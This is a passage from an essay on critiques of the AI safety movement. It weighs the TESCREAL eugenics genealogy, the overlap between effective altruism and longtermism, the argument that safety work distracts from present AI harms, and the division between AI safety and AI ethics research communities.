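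Those sources show that the two causes shared people very early. Toby Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004. He was a researcher at FHI in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Bostrom helped make its first logo. That same year, on a utilitarian forum, Carl Shulman posted an agenda that Gleiberman finds almost identical to the later longtermist one. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, was writing a thesis on the far future when he spoke to the press in 2010 and 2011 about giving to the poor.

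The evidence that anyone was hiding this is weaker. In 2012 MacAskill wrote on a public forum that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animals, and that arguments about existential risk then often convinced them. Gleiberman quotes his comment as a sign of the core agenda, but it also describes people changing their minds. Someone trying to do "the most good" might choose bednets or AI depending on what else they believe, so a group could have used the phrase for both without planning to mislead. Gleiberman does not doubt that everyone involved sincerely believed they were doing good.

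Karnofsky's slow change of mind also fits her account badly. He co-founded GiveWell, one of the two organisations to which she traces the movement's origins, years before he came to see misaligned AI as a real risk. One of the most powerful people in the movement therefore came to AI late, which largely matches the usual story.

One of Gleiberman's footnotes matters more for the history of alignment than the argument about recruitment does. It cites a 2002 MIRI document as one example of transhumanists telling donors that their goals would save or improve the most lives per dollar. MIRI was making the kind of argument now associated with effective altruism nine years before that movement had a name. In this respect, people like MIRI's founders may have contributed as much to the movement as they later gained from it.

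### The chain from eugenics to general AI

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024), writing in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed, argue that the drive to build general AI has its roots much further back, in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that many eugenicists' attitudes survive in it. Gebru is a computer scientist, and Torres is a philosopher who says they belonged to the movement for ten years and worked largely on AI safety. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, which *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, lists as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism.

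Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. Francis Galton's followers tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and their movement declined in the 1970s. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to change people within one generation. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of this wave. Different kinds of evidence support the connections they draw.

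| Link | What connects the two ends | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to transhumanism | Julian Huxley promoted both | Shared person |
| Huxley to the Extropians | The idea of surpassing human biology | Resemblance |
| Extropians to MIRI and FHI | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg were on the Extropians' list | Shared people |
| FHI to effective altruism and longtermism | Ord; *Astronomical Waste* | Shared people and texts |
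| The movement to AI companies | DeepMind's founders took part in it before they started the company | Shared people |
| Eugenicists' attitudes to attitudes in AI today | Interest in intelligence and in improving people | Resemblance |

The biologist Julian Huxley is a solid first link between eugenics and transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which goes through the paper one ideology at a time, describes him as developing transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society. The dates don't quite fit, since the text Globaia quotes is from 1957 and Huxley became president in 1959. But an article from the University of Fribourg confirms that he held the post until 1962 and kept promoting eugenics after the Second World War.

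The next connection, from Huxley to the Extropians, is weaker. The Extropy Institute was founded in 1988, more than 25 years after Huxley's presidency. The Extropians were libertarians who wanted people to choose their own enhancements, while Galton's followers wanted to control who had children. The connections are strong again from the Extropians onwards, because the founders' early emails show who knew whom.

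Most of the argument's moral force comes from the last link, which the genealogy supports least. Some people in the field do hold views that Gebru and Torres would call second-wave eugenics, such as Wei Dai's interest in embryo selection and Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of raising human intelligence. But people condemn Galton's successors mainly for coercion and for ranking races. Showing that racism is widespread among people building AI today would take evidence about those people, which Huxley's career doesn't provide.

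Torres also objects to how the field uses the word "humanity". They told Hendrix that it covers whatever descendants people might have, so our species could vanish within a decade without this counting as "human extinction". Torres is right that Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows this. Metcalf went further and said that for these people, existential risk "is humans continuing to exist". That claim leaves out the other half of Bostrom's definition, the destruction of intelligent life, which is what most people who work on alignment say they fear.

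In an earlier history, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), S. J. Beard and Torres divided research on existential risk into three waves. Transhumanist hopes shaped the first wave, while effective altruism and longtermism shaped the second. Researchers in the third tried to find common ground with other academic disciplines. The third wave does not fit easily into the TESCREAL account, which treats the first two as a single movement.

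### What a shared ancestry proves

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes the seven as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. One reason for doubt is that people in the bundle disagree about nearly every practical question. OpenAI, for example, is trying to build general AI, while MIRI wants governments to stop its development. In a series for Truthdig, Torres answers that the "boosters" and the "doomers" have a common origin. That explains why both groups think general AI would be among the most important events in history, but not why one is trying to build it and the other wants to stop it.

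Showing that an argument shares its origins with other ideas also doesn't refute it. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, but that is no reason to reject the periodic table. Whether Wiener's 1960 warning was right doesn't depend on whether transhumanists later repeated it.

However, if people believe in AI risk only because their friends do, their number is no evidence that the risk is real. The best test is whether people outside the group came to the same conclusion. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio both did, after long careers in mainstream AI. They had read Bostrom or heard from people who had, so they weren't fully independent, but the argument had to persuade them without the community's help.

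Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about general AI now. The companies' early history somewhat supports this, since the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knew the movement's ideas well. But the claim is counterfactual. In 1965 Good was already predicting an intelligence explosion, and large companies had commercial reasons to build better language models whatever their staff believed about humanity's future in space. Torres also accepts that many employees of these companies reject the ideologies or have never noticed them.

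Gebru and Torres reach practical conclusions similar to MIRI's, despite the two sides' hostility to each other. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of a system meant to know everything. MIRI wants work on such systems to halt. Torres says even the most extreme doomers want general AI as soon as possible. This was true of Yudkowsky in 2000 but describes his current view poorly.

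### The objection to ranking causes

In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Alice Crary (2021) objects to how effective altruists reason. She argues that the movement's institutions presuppose consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an action make it right or wrong, and that some effective altruists are wrong to say their project doesn't depend on any moral theory. She also rejects the detached "point of view of the universe" that consequentialists sometimes say moral thinking should take. If she is right, the idea of doing the "most good" is confused, and nobody has the authority to rank charities by it.

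Much of the case for alignment takes the form Crary attacks, from Bostrom's calculations about delay to Lifland's estimates of cost per life. Most of Lifland's critics wanted better numbers, but Crary holds that no number would be adequate, because no neutral scale can rank the two kinds of work.

Crary's objection weakens the claim that AI should come first much more than the claim that it is dangerous. A parent who fears that AI will kill her children doesn't need to take the universe's point of view to want somebody to prevent it. The critique matters most for funders, who have to choose between causes. It would give them a reason to stop comparing causes by a single measure, but it wouldn't help them decide what to fund instead.

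### Whether distant dangers crowd out present harms

A more common political complaint is that talk of distant catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now. AlgorithmWatch took this position in 2025. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call it the "distraction argument", which holds that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely disasters postpones justice for marginalised groups. Critics of AI ethics, in turn, complain that demands for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

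*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the best figures in favour of the distraction argument. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

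The gap between 11 and 78 per cent is partly due to how Silva and Oduro designed the study. They put each paper in exactly one category and defined ethics as research on harms that AI does to people and groups, so a safety paper that discussed discrimination at length would probably have counted as ethics. They acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision.

Growth in safety's share also doesn't show that ethics lost anything. The number of papers at the ten conferences nearly tripled, from 6,946 to 20,160. The number at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society grew slightly faster, from 138 to 459, which raised their share from 2.0 to 2.3 per cent. Those three don't publish all ethics research, but if safety had been drawing researchers away from ethics, they would be an obvious place to see it.

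The critics have better evidence in company policy. Most safety frameworks published by leading AI companies specify when the company should act on weapons, hacking or loss of control, but include nothing comparable for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere. A company that leaves discrimination out of its framework has made a choice about what counts as safety. That choice may not have displaced anything, since the company might otherwise have published no framework at all.

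Politicians' attention is limited too. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. But Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points to a Senate group's AI plan that made headlines mainly for promoting innovation, though it included a section on risks. In that case, hopes for commercial gain probably competed with present harms for attention at least as much as fears of extinction did.

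The community's own interests have also shifted towards more immediate risks. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a computer-assisted study of how the community writes about AI risk, found a shift towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and a smaller one after GPT-4. Most of the community's writers covered the whole range of risks, so the change didn't come from one camp replacing another.

Critics often blame longtermism for the neglect of present harms, but the people they quote don't always reason like longtermists. When Max Tegmark was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that extinction "is not something in the very distant future" and that nothing else would matter afterwards. His answer assumes that the disaster is near and likely, and a person who cared nothing for future generations could have given it. One can still call it a bad answer to people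 the police are watching now.

### Two research communities

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from each field, scored each author by their papers, and looked at who wrote with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

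The divide can look less stark in the same data, since 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. A single keyword from the other field is enough to put an author in this group, so many of them probably work mostly in one field. Still, many researchers have at least touched on the other field's subjects, even though they seldom write with its specialists. The study also leaves out papers that never went to a conference, which include much of the alignment literature.

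Some researchers think the division rests on a mistake about what safety means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on biased hiring software would then be safety research. The dispute over distraction would remain, but as a dispute about priorities within one field, as when doctors argue about how much to spend on cancer and how much on malaria. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the conflict only "apparent".

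*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who identify four ways researchers respond to the divide: confronting the other side, ignoring it, working alongside it without mixing, and trying to build critical bridges. They favour building bridges around shared problems, which doesn't require the two communities to agree about the far future.

### Where insiders agree

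Many of the outsiders' observations would not surprise people in the field. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, a writer using the name Sven Rone warned that effective altruism's reliance on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried created conflicts with its own standards of critical thinking. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes the warning as prescient. Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy three years later concerned the same kind of influence. Critics who think the field worries too much about extinction agree with Yudkowsky, a founder who thinks it worried too little, that a few funders shaped what people in the field said and studied.

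Insiders also recognise the insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who feared existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. This spared them some of academia's faults but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts to avoid deferring to other people's opinions. That request would be sensible in any field, but it is consistent with Ahmed's observation that reputation matters a great deal in this one.

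The most striking agreement is about the race to build general AI, for which Torres holds the movement responsible. Ngo makes a similar charge from inside the field in *What just happened?*, and notes that outside authors such as Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby have made the same observation.

Torres and Ngo give different explanations for why people in the alignment field have worked to build advanced AI. Torres argues that people who believe general AI will bring either utopia or extinction will naturally want to build it themselves, whereas Ngo blames convenient reasoning by people who meant to put safety first. Torres's explanation fits the founding of MIRI, but Ngo's better fits the safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who went on to build stronger models.
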